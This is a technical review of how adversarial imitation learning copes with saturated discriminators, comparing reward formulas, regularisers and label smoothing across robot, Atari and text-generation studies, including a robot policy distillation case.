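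Runs that miss their target gap would have to be excluded because their discriminators' confidence would not match. If the slope matters, the penalised runs should produce better policies at the same gap. If any method of restraining the discriminator is enough, runs with a smaller gap should do better with or without the penalty. If slope had an effect only with the off-policy learner, that would suggest that the bound mainly protects the value network from sharp changes in the reward. A language-model policy trained with GRPO, which has no value network, would then benefit less from a Lipschitz bound.

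## Changing the reward or the update rule instead

Gradient penalties, bottlenecks and spectral normalisation all restrict what the discriminator can compute. Other methods leave its smoothness unconstrained and either add a different kind of term to its loss or change the formula that turns its score into a reward.

### A bonus for varied rewards

Zhang, Luo and Yu (2022), in *Improve Generated Adversarial Imitation Learning with Reward Variance Regularization*, argue that the discriminator should act as a teacher rather than an opponent. GAIL's loss does not penalise a flat reward, so their method, GAIL-VR, adds a bonus for variation in the rewards:

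$$\max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(1-D)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(\hat R(s,a)-V(s))^2\big]$$

Here $\hat R$ is the discounted sum of the rewards $-\log(1-D)$ from a given step onwards, and $V$ is a value network's prediction of that sum. Training first fits $V$ to $\hat R$. It then holds $V$ fixed and updates the discriminator both to classify well and to widen the gap between $\hat R$ and $V$. If $V$ is accurate, the remaining gap reflects actions that turned out better or worse than average, so widening it increases the variance of the advantages used to update the policy.

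The bonus is better at preventing saturation than at reversing it, because its gradient with respect to a sample's logit is proportional to both $\hat R - V$ and $D$, and saturation makes both small. If every learner sample earns exactly the same return, $\hat R$ equals $V$ and the gradient is zero. The bonus also doesn't distinguish useful variation from random variation, so only the classification loss ties the rewards to the expert's behaviour.

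Zhang and colleagues tested GAIL-VR on robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator against plain GAIL, a Wasserstein version, GAIL with a gradient penalty, and Baram and colleagues' model-based method. GAIL-VR learned faster and reached a higher final return on most tasks. They report that it converged about 30% faster on average across their experiments and raised scores in at least four Atari games and four locomotion tasks. On HalfCheetah, the policy's gradients also shrank much more slowly than under plain GAIL. The bonus is designed to enlarge those gradients, so the higher returns are better evidence that it helps.

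GRPO has no value network, but a similar bonus could be based on the variance of the discriminator's rewards within each group of responses. The discriminator could then increase the bonus by multiplying all its rewards by a constant, but GRPO's normalization would cancel that constant.

### A reward formula found by search

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Wasserstein Distance guided Adversarial Imitation Learning with Reward Shape Exploration*, questioned whether one logarithmic reward formula could suit every environment. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, automated the search for a better one:

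1. Start with the three common formulas and a fourth, $-f e^f$, from a method called FAIRL.
2. Show pairs of formulas and their scores to GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, which writes code for a new formula.
3. Train a policy with each new formula, and score it by the Wasserstein distance between the policy's behaviour and the expert's.
4. Keep the ten best formulas and repeat.

The search tested 200 candidates in three hours, all on a simplified version of the video game *Space Invaders*. The best was

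$$r(f) = \tfrac12\,\sigma(f)\,[\tanh(f)+1] = \sigma(f)\,\sigma(2f)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, so $\sigma(f)$ is just $D$. Chirra and colleagues call the resulting method Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning (DAIL).

| Logit $f$ | $D$ | DAIL | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.0003 | $4\times10^{-11}$ | 0.0003 | −8.00 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.13 | −2.13 |
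| −1 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.31 | −1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 1.31 | −0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 2.13 | −0.13 |

DAIL's reward is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, steepest just above $f=0$. Of the three common rewards, $-\log(1-D)$ has no maximum, $\log D$ has no minimum and $f$ has neither. In Chirra and colleagues' runs, most learner samples had logits between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2 that they associate with near-random behaviour. At $f=-2$, GAIL's reward is still 18% of its value at $f=0$, while DAIL's is under 1%. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this steeper drop lets DAIL filter out poor behaviour while still distinguishing between moderately good samples.

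On the game used for the search, DAIL reduced the distance to the expert's behaviour by 20% compared with GAIL and raised the return by 12.5%. Chirra and colleagues also tested the formula on two unseen games and five simulated robot tasks, with ten demonstrations each and a gradient penalty on the discriminator. With a random policy scored as 0 and the expert as 1, DAIL scored 0.66 on *Asterix* and 1.01 on *Breakout*, while GAIL scored 0.52 and 0.85. On the robot tasks, DAIL had a higher mean than the four starting formulas, but its median was slightly below the logit's.

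Another hand-designed formula, $e^{f/2}-1$, did about as well as DAIL on the five robot tasks, with an average score of 1.02 against 1.00, but it scored about zero on both unseen games. Its negative rewards may have led the agent to end the games early, which it could not do in the robot tasks because their episodes had a fixed length.

DAIL's formula would make saturation worse. For very negative logits, GAIL's reward is close to $e^f$ and DAIL's is close to $e^{3f}$. At $f=-8$, the slope of DAIL's reward is about three million times smaller than GAIL's. The formula worked because the logits stayed moderate, and its advantage depended on how Chirra and colleagues regularised the discriminator. These are average scores over the three games:

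| Discriminator regulariser | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Without a regulariser, GAIL leads by 0.05, about one standard error of the difference, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Both in this setting and with the entropy bonus, GAIL's lead comes almost entirely from *Asterix*.

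### Exploding gradients and reward clipping

Policy updates can also become too large. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained several versions of GAIL on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with 11 runs of each. Versions with stochastic policies always converged. Over 36% of the runs with deterministic policies failed, though the successful ones converged about ten times faster than those with stochastic policies.

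Wang and colleagues explain this by treating a deterministic policy as a normal distribution whose standard deviation $\sigma$ shrinks to zero. If the policy's mean action is $h$ and the expert's action is $a$, the derivative of the log-density with respect to $h$ is $(a-h)/\sigma^2$. When $a-h=0.5$, the derivative rises from 0.5 at $\sigma=1$ to 50 at $\sigma=0.1$. They conclude that a large disagreement with the expert makes the gradient explode.

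However, the gradient in their theorem also contains the policy's density at the expert's action, which shrinks faster than $1/\sigma^2$ grows, so in this example their product falls from about 0.18 to 0.0007. The proof does not address this, so the failed runs are better evidence of explosion than the theorem is. Blondé and colleagues' work suggests another possible cause of the failures. These deterministic policies follow the slope of a value network, and a steep reward can make that slope very large.

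The reward $-\log(1-D)$ grows without limit as $D$ approaches 1, so Wang and colleagues cap it at 5, a technique they call CREDO. The cap reduced the number of failed runs on all three tasks. Wang and colleagues also argue that the logit is a safer reward because a narrower range of $D$ produces values above any limit. With a limit of 5, that range is nearly the same for both rewards, starting at $D=0.99331$ for the logit and 0.99326 for $-\log(1-D)$, so any benefit of the logit probably has another cause.

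It is also unclear which rewards the cap affected. Wang and colleagues found $D$ close to 1 in several deterministic runs, but they describe the samples they measured as the expert's in one place and the learner's in another. If the samples were the expert's, the values near 1 are ordinary saturation, and the learner's rewards may have been far from the cap.

A cap creates a new flat region. In the bell-curve example with $m=2$, where $f=4x$, the cap takes effect at about $x=1.25$. A learner sample there gets the same reward as one at the expert's mean of $x=2$. This plateau should recede as the policy improves, because the retrained discriminator becomes less confident. But the cap does not change the flat region at the other end, where a sample at $x=-2$ still gets only 0.0003.

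Clipping at both ends can turn small differences into exact ties. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this kind of clipping for a language model's token rewards. If the reward is the logit clipped to between −5 and 5, 77% of the learner's samples in the bell-curve example receive exactly −5. With $m=3$, the share is 98%, and all the samples in a group of eight would tie about 89% of the time. Those groups would give GRPO no learning signal, although the original logits ranked the samples correctly.

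Smooth formulas can have the same problem once a lower limit cuts them off. *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025) uses AMP's reward, $1-0.25(d-1)^2$, where $d$ is the discriminator's raw score, and bounds it between 0 and 1. Every score of −1 or lower therefore earns zero. AMP trains its discriminator to output −1 on the learner's samples, so a successful discriminator gives those samples scores where this flat region begins.

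### Training as a control problem

*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) describes GAIL's training with equations for how the discriminator and policy change over time. Ideally, training ends with $D=1/2$ everywhere and a policy identical to the expert's. It can settle there only if that state is an equilibrium, where both models stop changing.

Luo and colleagues prove that with GAIL's entropy bonus, the desired end point, where the policy matches the expert and $D=1/2$ everywhere, is not an equilibrium. All imitation rewards are equal there, so the entropy bonus alone moves the policy away from the expert. Without the bonus, the end point is an equilibrium. Ho and Ermon set the bonus to zero on all but one of their tasks, so this result cannot explain most difficulties with the original method.

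Engineers steer an unstable system by adding a correction called a controller. For a simplified problem with one-step episodes, Luo and colleagues add one controller to the discriminator and one to the policy. They prove that training then converges to the desired end point if it starts close enough. But the policy's controller requires the expert's action probabilities, which are unknown. Their practical method, C-GAIL, therefore keeps only the discriminator's controller, which subtracts a penalty from its objective on both expert and learner samples:

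$$\frac{k}{2}\Big(D-\frac12\Big)^2$$

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this version has no convergence guarantee. It also does not correct the policy's drift, so any improvement must come from something other than the equilibrium they set out to restore.

The penalty does not always prevent saturation either. For a learner sample far from all expert samples, the discriminator minimises $-\log(1-D)+\frac{k}{2}(D-\frac12)^2$. The minimum is still at $D=0$ if $k$ is 2 or less, and at about $D=0.35$ if $k$ is 10. Luo and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 1 and 10 with plain GAIL, and all three made training faster and steadier. When $D$ is close to zero, a $k$ of 1 halves the gradient that pushes the logit down, but a $k$ of 0.1 reduces it by only 5%, so the benefit at 0.1 is hard to attribute to less saturation.

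The main test added the penalty to DAC on five simulated robot tasks, with five random seeds and between 4 and 18 demonstrations. With four demonstrations, the number of updates needed to reach 95% of the maximum return fell from 510,000 to 60,000 on Hopper and from 920,000 to 340,000 on Ant, but only from 430,000 to 410,000 on Walker2d. At the end of training, the Wasserstein distance between the learner's states and the expert's was less than half what it was with ordinary DAC.

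Adding C-GAIL's penalty to plain GAIL mainly made results more consistent. On Ant, the return rose from 2,087 ± 187 to 2,411 ± 21, against the expert's 2,408. The average score rose in four of five Atari games, including from −7 to 429 in *Q\*bert*, but fell slightly in *Seaquest*. A diffusion-based version of GAIL had exceeded the expert's returns on HalfCheetah and Ant. The penalty lowered its returns on both tasks, bringing them closer to the expert's, which is arguably better imitation.

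### The discriminator or the reward formula

GAIL-VR and C-GAIL both change the discriminator's loss, so their gains suggest a fault in how the discriminator trains. CREDO and DAIL leave that loss unchanged and change only the reward formula. DAIL shows that the formula can greatly affect performance when the logits are moderate. The effect was clearest with spectral normalisation, where DAIL scored 0.80 and GAIL scored 0.32.

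The constant part of the reward may explain some of that gap. Near $f=0$, GAIL's reward is roughly $0.69+0.5f$ and DAIL's is roughly $0.25+0.375f$, so under DAIL a given difference in logits changes the reward about twice as much relative to what the agent earns just by staying alive. This would help in games where the agent can prolong an episode, but not with a language model that receives one reward per response under GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

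But no reward formula can separate samples to which the discriminator gives the same logit. In *KlaskTron-IL*, the logit varied by less than 0.1 over the full range of distances between peg and ball, so $D$ stayed between 0.50 and 0.52. GAIL's reward is not flat at those values, so the weak signal came from the discriminator rather than the formula. But the narrow range may not explain why the agent played badly. The agent's actions were at the limit of ±1.0 metres per second on 99.65% of steps, while the expert's never exceeded ±0.2, so the discriminator could have distinguished them by speed alone.

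The evidence suggests that saturation comes mainly from the discriminator, while the reward formula affects how much of the remaining signal reaches the policy. Measuring the rank correlation between the logit and the true return on the learner's own samples can help find the cause in a particular system. If the correlation is high but the policy has stalled, the reward formula or the policy update is more likely at fault. If the correlation is close to zero, a new formula is unlikely to help.

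## Label smoothing and a vision-language-action robot policy

Label smoothing changes only the targets in the discriminator's loss. An expert sample gets a target such as 0.9 instead of 1, and in the two-sided version a learner sample also gets a target such as 0.1 instead of 0. This discourages confident outputs but does not necessarily help the discriminator rank the learner's samples. In *TAD*, the robot study mentioned earlier, several runs that included smoothing avoided saturation but still failed to improve the policy.

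### Why GAN researchers soften only one label

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, brought this technique from the 1980s to image GANs. If real samples have the target $\alpha$ and generated samples the target $\beta$, the ideal discriminator becomes

$$D' = \frac{\alpha p + \beta q}{p+q} = \beta + (\alpha-\beta)\,D$$

where $D = p/(p+q)$ is the ideal discriminator with ordinary labels. Salimans and colleagues objected to the term $\beta q$. Where the generator produces many samples and real data are almost absent, $D'$ stays near $\beta$, so bad samples have no incentive to move towards the data. They therefore set $\beta$ to zero and softened only the real label, which is one-sided smoothing.

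The problem with a positive $\beta$ is that the score becomes flat. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* makes a stronger claim, that a positive $\beta$ gives the discriminator a peak near the generator's mistakes and so reinforces them, but the formula doesn't support this. $D'$ rises wherever $D$ rises, so it cannot have a peak where $D$ has none.

The tutorial also recommends smoothing because an overconfident discriminator can give an image generator very large gradients, which is a different problem from the vanishing reward. Smoothing penalises the extreme logits that cause these large gradients. For vanishing gradients, the tutorial recommends changing the generator's loss and leaving the discriminator strong.

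### The effect on the two bell curves

With targets of 0.9 and 0.1, the ideal discriminator and its logit are

$$D' = 0.1 + 0.8D, \qquad f' = \log\frac{0.1+0.8D}{0.9-0.8D}$$

However far apart the two distributions are, $D'$ stays between 0.1 and 0.9 and $f'$ between about −2.2 and 2.2. In the bell-curve example with $m=2$, where the ordinary logit is $4x$, the slope of the smoothed logit is

$$\frac{df'}{dx} = \frac{3.2\,D(1-D)}{D'(1-D')}$$

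When $D$ is close to zero, the numerator is also close to zero, while the denominator is about 0.09. One-sided smoothing instead gives $D'=0.9D$ and a slope of $4(1-D)/(1-0.9D)$.

| $x$ | Logit, no smoothing | Slope | Logit, expert label only | Slope | Logit, both labels | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −12 | 4 | −12.11 | 4.00 | −2.20 | 0.0002 |
| −2 | −8 | 4 | −8.11 | 4.00 | −2.19 | 0.012 |
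| −1 | −4 | 4 | −4.11 | 3.99 | −2.05 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −0.20 | 3.64 | 0 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2.19 | 0.013 | 2.19 | 0.012 |

Two-sided smoothing limits the size of the reward by flattening it. At the learner's mean of $x=-2$, it cuts the logit's slope from 4 to about 0.012. Softening only the expert's label leaves the slope there almost unchanged and flattens the logit on the expert's side, where the learner needs less guidance. This one-sided smoothing introduces a small bias, because a learner that matches the expert perfectly gets $D'=0.45$ and a logit of −0.20 instead of zero.

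The slope averages about 0.33 over all the learner's samples with two-sided smoothing and 4 without it. But about 86% of the average with smoothing comes from the 16% of samples to the right of $x=-1$.

The slope of GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is already small at $x=-2$, and two-sided smoothing lowers it only from 0.0013 to 0.0012. Smoothing reduces the logit's slope much more, which removes the even spacing that made the logit attractive. For small $D$, the smoothed logit is approximately $-2.2+8.9D$, while GAIL's unsmoothed reward is approximately $D$. GRPO removes the constant $-2.2$ and the factor $8.9$, so the two rewards lead to the same update.

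*Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D(x)) Alternative* (2017) defends softening the generated label, arguing that the problem arises with the generator loss $\log(1-D)$ but not with $-\log D$. The argument is based on the gradient with respect to the logit, which for $-\log D$ has size $1-D'$, or about 0.9 on a firmly rejected sample. That is large, but the generator receives this gradient multiplied by the slope of the logit, which is 0.012 at the learner's mean, so the product is about 0.011.

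### Samples that do not overlap

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic about two-sided smoothing in *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training*. In their setting, an encoder learns features that hide which source a sample came from, and a discriminator tries to identify the source. They prove that smoothing is equivalent to comparing two mixtures, which are $0.9p+0.1q$ and $0.1p+0.9q$ for the targets used here. They argue that smoothing relieves vanishing gradients by extending the supports, since each mixture contains some of both distributions.

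An ideal discriminator still has no useful gradient even though the mixtures overlap. If $p$ and $q$ are completely separate, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the mixtures is about 0.37, compared with 0.69 between the original distributions. It is the same whether the distributions are 1 unit apart or 100, so moving the learner's samples closer to the expert's does not reduce it until they reach them.

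*Amortised MAP Inference for Image Super-resolution* makes a similar objection to one-sided smoothing. Smoothing adds almost the same amount to the loss of every classifier that separates the two sets of samples, so it doesn't favour one whose scores would guide the generator. Instance noise avoids this problem.

Two-sided smoothing can even erase useful differences. The derivative of the loss on a learner sample with respect to its logit is $D$ with ordinary labels and $D-0.1$ with a target of 0.1, which changes sign at a logit of −2.2. Suppose a poor response has a logit of −8 and a better one −4. Under ordinary labels, both derivatives are small (0.0003 and 0.018), so training barely changes the two scores. Under smoothing, they are about −0.10 and −0.08, so training moves both scores up towards the same value, −2.2. In the earlier one-trait example, smoothing stops the weight at 2.2 instead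 of letting it grow without limit, but every learner sample still gets the same reward.

Any benefit must therefore come from how real networks differ from ideal ones. With smoothing, a network that has memorised a few demonstrations no longer gains by making its logits ever larger, so its weights can stay smaller and its output less steep. Zhang and colleagues found that smoothing raised average accuracy on rotated handwritten digits from 52.1% to 62.1% and made the encoder's gradients steadier. In imitation experiments by Blondé and colleagues, smoothing helped mainly when combined with spectral normalisation.

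### A robot policy trained from stored trajectories

A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *TAD* (Trajectory-only Adversarial Distillation) trains one such policy, the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA-OFT, in a simulator. A robot arm must put an object on a plate in scenes that vary between attempts.

The teacher has the same architecture as the student and had already been trained on the task with GRPO. It puts the object on the plate at some point in 93.8% of evaluation episodes (success-once), and the object is still there when time runs out in 77.3% (success-at-end). After supervised training on a different set of demonstrations, the student starts at 26.2% success-once and 20.3% success-at-end.

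TAD assumes that the teacher can supply recorded behaviour but not the probabilities of its actions, as with a commercial robot system that only returns commands. The final method works as follows:

1. Run the teacher for 1,280 episodes and record the robot's eight joint positions at each of ten decision points, which gives 12,800 expert samples. This set never grows.
2. Run the student for 256 episodes and record the same joint positions.
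3. Score each student sample with the current discriminator, a small network with two hidden layers, and use the logit as the reward.
4. Add up the ten rewards in each episode and compare the totals within groups of episodes on the same task, as in GRPO.
5. Update the policy on the new episodes. In parallel, update the discriminator on the teacher's set and the last four batches of student samples, with targets of 0.9 and 0.1.

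The discriminator's input does not include the images, the object or the order of the positions. With two-sided smoothing of 0.1, an ideal discriminator's reward at each decision lies between −2.2 and 2.2, so an episode's total lies between about −22 and 22.

### The runs that avoided saturation and still failed

The first version gave the discriminator both states and actions, used GAIL's reward and updated the discriminator 100 times per training step. The discriminator's accuracy approached 0.998 within a few steps, and the student's success-once ended at 25.4%, no better than at the start. This looks like a standard case of saturation. To address it, the next version cut the discriminator updates to eight per step, changed the discriminator's learning rate and added two-sided label smoothing of 0.1. Discriminator accuracy then stayed between 0.7 and 0.8, but success remained around 26%.

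Smoothing probably did little to lower the accuracy. $D'$ is above 0.5 exactly when $D$ is, so an ideal discriminator classifies every sample the same way with or without two-sided smoothing. In the bell-curve example, accuracy is 97.7% in both cases. The reduction in updates is a more likely cause. If so, an accuracy of 0.7 to 0.8 shows only that the discriminator had too little training to separate the samples, not that the student had come to resemble the teacher. In Diwan and colleagues' test on the simulated humanoid, a discriminator given time to train against a paused policy soon separated the samples perfectly, which supports this reading.

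| Discriminator inputs | Other settings | Policy learning rate | Success-once |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and actions | GAIL's reward, 100 discriminator updates per step | 0.00001 or lower | 25.4% |
| States and actions | 8 updates per step, smoothing | 0.00001 or lower | about 26% |
| States and actions | 20 updates per step, smoothing, true task reward added | 0.00001 or lower | 26.6% |
| Joint positions | Logit reward, weight decay, stored student samples | 0.000002 | 26.2% |
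| Joint positions | Same discriminator settings | 0.00005 | 68.8% |

The last two rows use the same discriminator settings, but the policy's learning rate is 25 times higher in the last row, which is the most likely cause of the increase from 26.2% to 68.8%. However, the amount of training also differed, and two runs at an intermediate rate of 0.00001 reached only about 28% success during training. The learning rate matters especially with GRPO because its normalisation prevents larger rewards from making up for updates that are too small.

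The paper compares adversarial training with on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores each action the student takes, so there is no discriminator to saturate. This method reached only 28.1% at a policy learning rate of 0.000002, but 81.6% at 0.00005. Adding the true task reward to one of the low-rate adversarial runs did not help, as the third row shows. If the policy barely improved at the low rate even with the teacher's scores, its failure to improve with a discriminator at that rate is weak evidence about the discriminator.

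In the first run, the discriminator saturated and the policy failed, but the policy might have failed at that learning rate with any reward, so the run does not show that saturation caused the failure. No run combined state-action inputs with the higher learning rate. It is therefore unclear whether the switch to joint positions was necessary, or whether smoothing and fewer updates would have made a difference once the policy could learn.

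### Continuing the successful run

Three more runs started from the successful policy at step 150, and each changed one setting. One added a gradient penalty to the discriminator, another mixed in a small task reward, and the third made four passes instead of one over each batch of episodes when updating the policy.

| Run | Success-once | Success-at-end |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, step 150 | 68.8% | 46.5% |
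| No change, step 280 | 66.4% | 44.1% |
| Gradient penalty, step 300 | 69.1% | 41.0% |
| Small task reward, step 300 | 69.5% | 46.5% |
| Four policy passes, step 300 | 76.6% | 58.6% |

Each evaluation used 256 episodes, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The gradient penalty's 0.3-point gain in success-once is well within that error. Its 5.5-point loss in success-at-end is about 1.3 standard errors of the difference, treating the evaluations as independent, so it could also be due to chance. It is unclear from the surviving records whether the penalty acted on $D$ or on the logit. This run is weak evidence for or against gradient penalties.

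The four-pass run improved by 7.8 and 12.1 points over its starting point, about 2.0 and 2.8 standard errors. The discriminator had the same teacher data and regularisation as before, so the policy could learn more from that reward than it had when it plateaued earlier. But the unchanged run was not evaluated at step 300, and its success during training largely overlapped with that of the four-pass run. A second training run of each could easily change the size of the gap.

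With four passes, TAD came close to the 81.6% and 59.4% reached by on-policy distillation, but TAD used five times as many student episodes and 12.5 times as many passes over batches of episodes. The study did not test a student that simply cloned the new teacher trajectories. The results show that this form of adversarial training can improve a large robot policy, but not that a discriminator was the best use of the data. They come from one task and one student architecture, with no repeat runs using different training seeds.

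The joint positions also leave out much of what matters to the task. In one evaluation episode, the robot put the object on the plate, then picked it up again and removed it. A discriminator that compares single joint positions cannot directly detect this, because the arm may pass through the same positions in a different order. But the gap between the two success measures was almost the same for on-policy distillation (22.2 points) as for TAD (22.3 points) at step 150, so the limited inputs may not be the main reason for these reversals.

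### Low accuracy in a table game

*KlaskTron-IL* reports a discriminator that was far from saturated throughout. Klask is a two-player table game in which each player moves a peg with a magnet under the board and tries to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. The researchers trained a GAIL agent in simulation for about 5 million steps. They froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the agent's samples exceeded 0.75, ran fewer simulations in parallel, and gave more weight to moments when someone scored.

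The discriminator's accuracy was between 55% and 60%, and its loss settled near 0.68, barely below the 0.69 it would have if it always output 0.5. The agent drifted passively towards the centre of the board, although on a plot of GAN training this loss could be mistaken for a sign that the policy had nearly matched its expert. In self-play, the agent scored 0.116 goals per episode, compared with 0.102 for a cloned policy, and ended more episodes by moving its own peg into the goal (20.1% against 15.7%).

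The discriminator's accuracy was low because the discriminator was weak, not because the agent imitated the expert closely. The agent was still easy to identify, since it nearly always commanded speeds at least five times the expert's. The paper does not isolate which measure weakened the discriminator, and each method's figures come from a single trained policy.

### Accuracy as a target

Both papers show why it is a mistake to tune a discriminator until its accuracy looks moderate. Accuracy can fall because the policy has moved closer to the expert, which is progress, or merely because the discriminator has had too little training to find the differences between them. The second explanation fits both TAD's second run and the Klask agent, and neither policy improved much. TAD's two joint-position runs reached 26.2% and 68.8% with the same discriminator settings, so even a discriminator that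 can train a good policy may appear useless when the policy's updates are too small.

Neither paper shows that saturation is harmless. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* argues that a discriminator should be free to overpower the generator, because only an optimal discriminator estimates the density ratio correctly. It adds that nobody had yet shown a compelling benefit from balancing the two. Repeating TAD's first two runs at the higher policy learning rate, with several seeds each, could test this for a robot policy. The simulator records whether each episode succeeds, so the same runs could also be used to measure the correlation between an episode's total reward and its success. If that correlation were equally low at discriminator accuracies of 0.998 and 0.75, weakening the discriminator would have removed the signs of saturation without making the reward more useful.

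## Applying the four remedies to text discriminators

Gradient penalties, spectral normalisation, information bottlenecks and label smoothing were developed mainly on images and simulated robots. Applying them to text is different because tokens are discrete and the discriminator is often a large pretrained language model. Researchers encountered saturated text discriminators as early as 2016, but mostly used other remedies.

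### Text GANs and maximum-likelihood training

The standard way to train a language model is maximum likelihood, in which the model learns to predict each token of a real text from the real tokens before it. This is behavioural cloning for text, and it has a similar weakness. The model learns to continue text written by people but must continue its own text when it generates, a mismatch called exposure bias. Researchers hoped that adversarial training would remove it.

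In *SeqGAN*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) rewarded a small recurrent network with the discriminator's $D$ for each finished sequence. To score a token in the middle, they had the policy complete the sequence several times and averaged the rewards. After only 20 epochs of maximum-likelihood pretraining, adversarial training improved the policy slowly and unstably. The policy was still writing almost at random, so the discriminator confidently rejected its text and nearly every action earned the same low reward. They solved this by pretraining the policy until it converged. They also saw the opposite failure, in which too many policy updates for each discriminator update left the discriminator undertrained and its reward misleading.

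SeqGAN appeared to beat maximum likelihood training. Seventy experts on Chinese poetry judged 54% of its poems to be human work, compared with 42% for maximum likelihood and 60% for real poems. On artificial sequences from a known model, which made it possible to compute the exact likelihood of each sample, SeqGAN's average negative log-likelihood was 8.74, compared with 9.04 for maximum likelihood (lower is better).

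Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, objected that such measures ignore diversity, so a model that repeats one good sentence scores well. Any language model can trade diversity for quality by lowering its temperature, which makes likely words even likelier. At a temperature of 0.4, a maximum-likelihood model scored 5.50 on the artificial task. They therefore compared quality and diversity together over a range of temperatures, and maximum likelihood beat every GAN trained by reinforcement learning throughout that range. They gave their own GAN 300 tuning trials and the maximum-likelihood model a sixth as many. Their best GANs had long pretraining and the smallest learning rates, so adversarial training probably changed them little. Pretraining can give the discriminator something to rank at the start, but it does not ensure a useful reward later.

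de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, did without pretraining. They expected a discriminator that judged whole sentences to give no signal early on, when it could easily identify every generated sentence. Their discriminator instead scored the text after every word, and the policy earned $2D-1$ each time. This formula is almost flat when $D$ is near zero, so it cannot itself prevent a vanishing reward. Scoring prefixes helps because an opening of one or two words can look real even when the complete sentence does not.

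They also used batches of 512 or more sentences to reduce noise in the policy's updates, and regularised the discriminator with dropout, weight decay and layer normalisation (which rescales the values inside each layer). Larger batches helped most, and the regularisers also helped substantially. None of 50 runs with different random seeds collapsed. On news text, the best discriminator learning rate was about 100 times the policy's, whereas a discriminator rate far below the policy's worked better in Orsini and colleagues' robot experiments. A ratio that works for robots may therefore not suit text.

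The resulting model, ScratchGAN, roughly matched maximum likelihood on some measures, and its sentences were slightly closer to real ones by a measure based on sentence embeddings. But its perplexity on news text, roughly the number of equally likely words it was choosing between, was 154, compared with 42 for maximum likelihood. Perplexity favours maximum likelihood, which trains a model to minimise it, but the gap is large. *InitialGAN* (2022) later reported beating maximum likelihood without pretraining, but training was slow because the policy had to generate text one token at a time.

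### Comparing responses in pairs

*TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2020) applied GAIL to pretrained models, with GPT-2 as the policy and RoBERTa as the discriminator, each with a little over 100 million parameters. Wu and colleagues argue that the ordinary sigmoid loss saturates quickly once the discriminator has learned the difference between real and generated text. A pretrained classifier learns this difference easily. After one epoch of training, a fresh RoBERTa classifier could distinguish real text from the output of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned by maximum likelihood with 94% accuracy, and from TextGAIL's output with 77% accuracy.

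Their contrastive discriminator reads a human response and a policy response to the same prompt, gives them scores $h_E$ and $h_\pi$, and learns to put the human one first. The policy's reward is

$$p_\pi = \frac{e^{h_\pi}}{e^{h_E}+e^{h_\pi}} = \sigma(h_\pi-h_E)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The discriminator's loss, $-\log\sigma(h_E-h_\pi)$, is the Bradley-Terry loss that developers also use to train reward models on human preferences.

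The policy update used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler relative of TRPO. Human sentences initially made up 30% of the policy's training batches and received a fixed reward of 2. Wu and colleagues removed one component at a time on a task where the model writes a sentence from three given words. BLEU-2 measures overlap with reference sentences, and Distinct-2 measures the variety of word pairs.

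| Version | Perplexity | BLEU-2 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextGAIL | 14.85 | 16.23 | 9.50 |
| Ordinary sigmoid discriminator | 17.26 | 13.72 | 8.40 |
| Discriminator without pretraining | 16.94 | 15.14 | 9.14 |
| No PPO | 111.08 | – | – |
| No human sentences in the policy's batches | 132.63 | – | – |

The maximum-likelihood model had a BLEU-2 of 15.74, so TextGAIL beat it only when it used both the contrastive loss and a pretrained discriminator. Human raters preferred TextGAIL on this task by 59.6% to 34.6%, and on story endings by 60.5% to 23.4%. They showed no significant preference on two tasks without prompts.

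The contrastive loss helped, but probably not by preventing saturation. Suppose the discriminator sees responses $a$ and $b$ and must decide which is the expert's. The odds in favour of $a$ are $p(a)q(b)$ to $p(b)q(a)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the expert's and policy's probabilities for that prompt. The ideal scores therefore satisfy

$$h(a)-h(b) = \log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} - \log\frac{p(b)}{q(b)}$$

The ideal score under the contrastive loss is the log-ratio $f$ that an ordinary discriminator learns, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The contrastive loss therefore also fails in the earlier one-trait example, where the weight keeps growing and every policy response gets the same score.

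The free constant is an advantage because the discriminator only has to compare answers to the same prompt and doesn't need a common scale for all prompts. Wu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the gain. In their ablation, they measured text quality, not the spread of the discriminator's scores, so the results cannot show whether saturation decreased.

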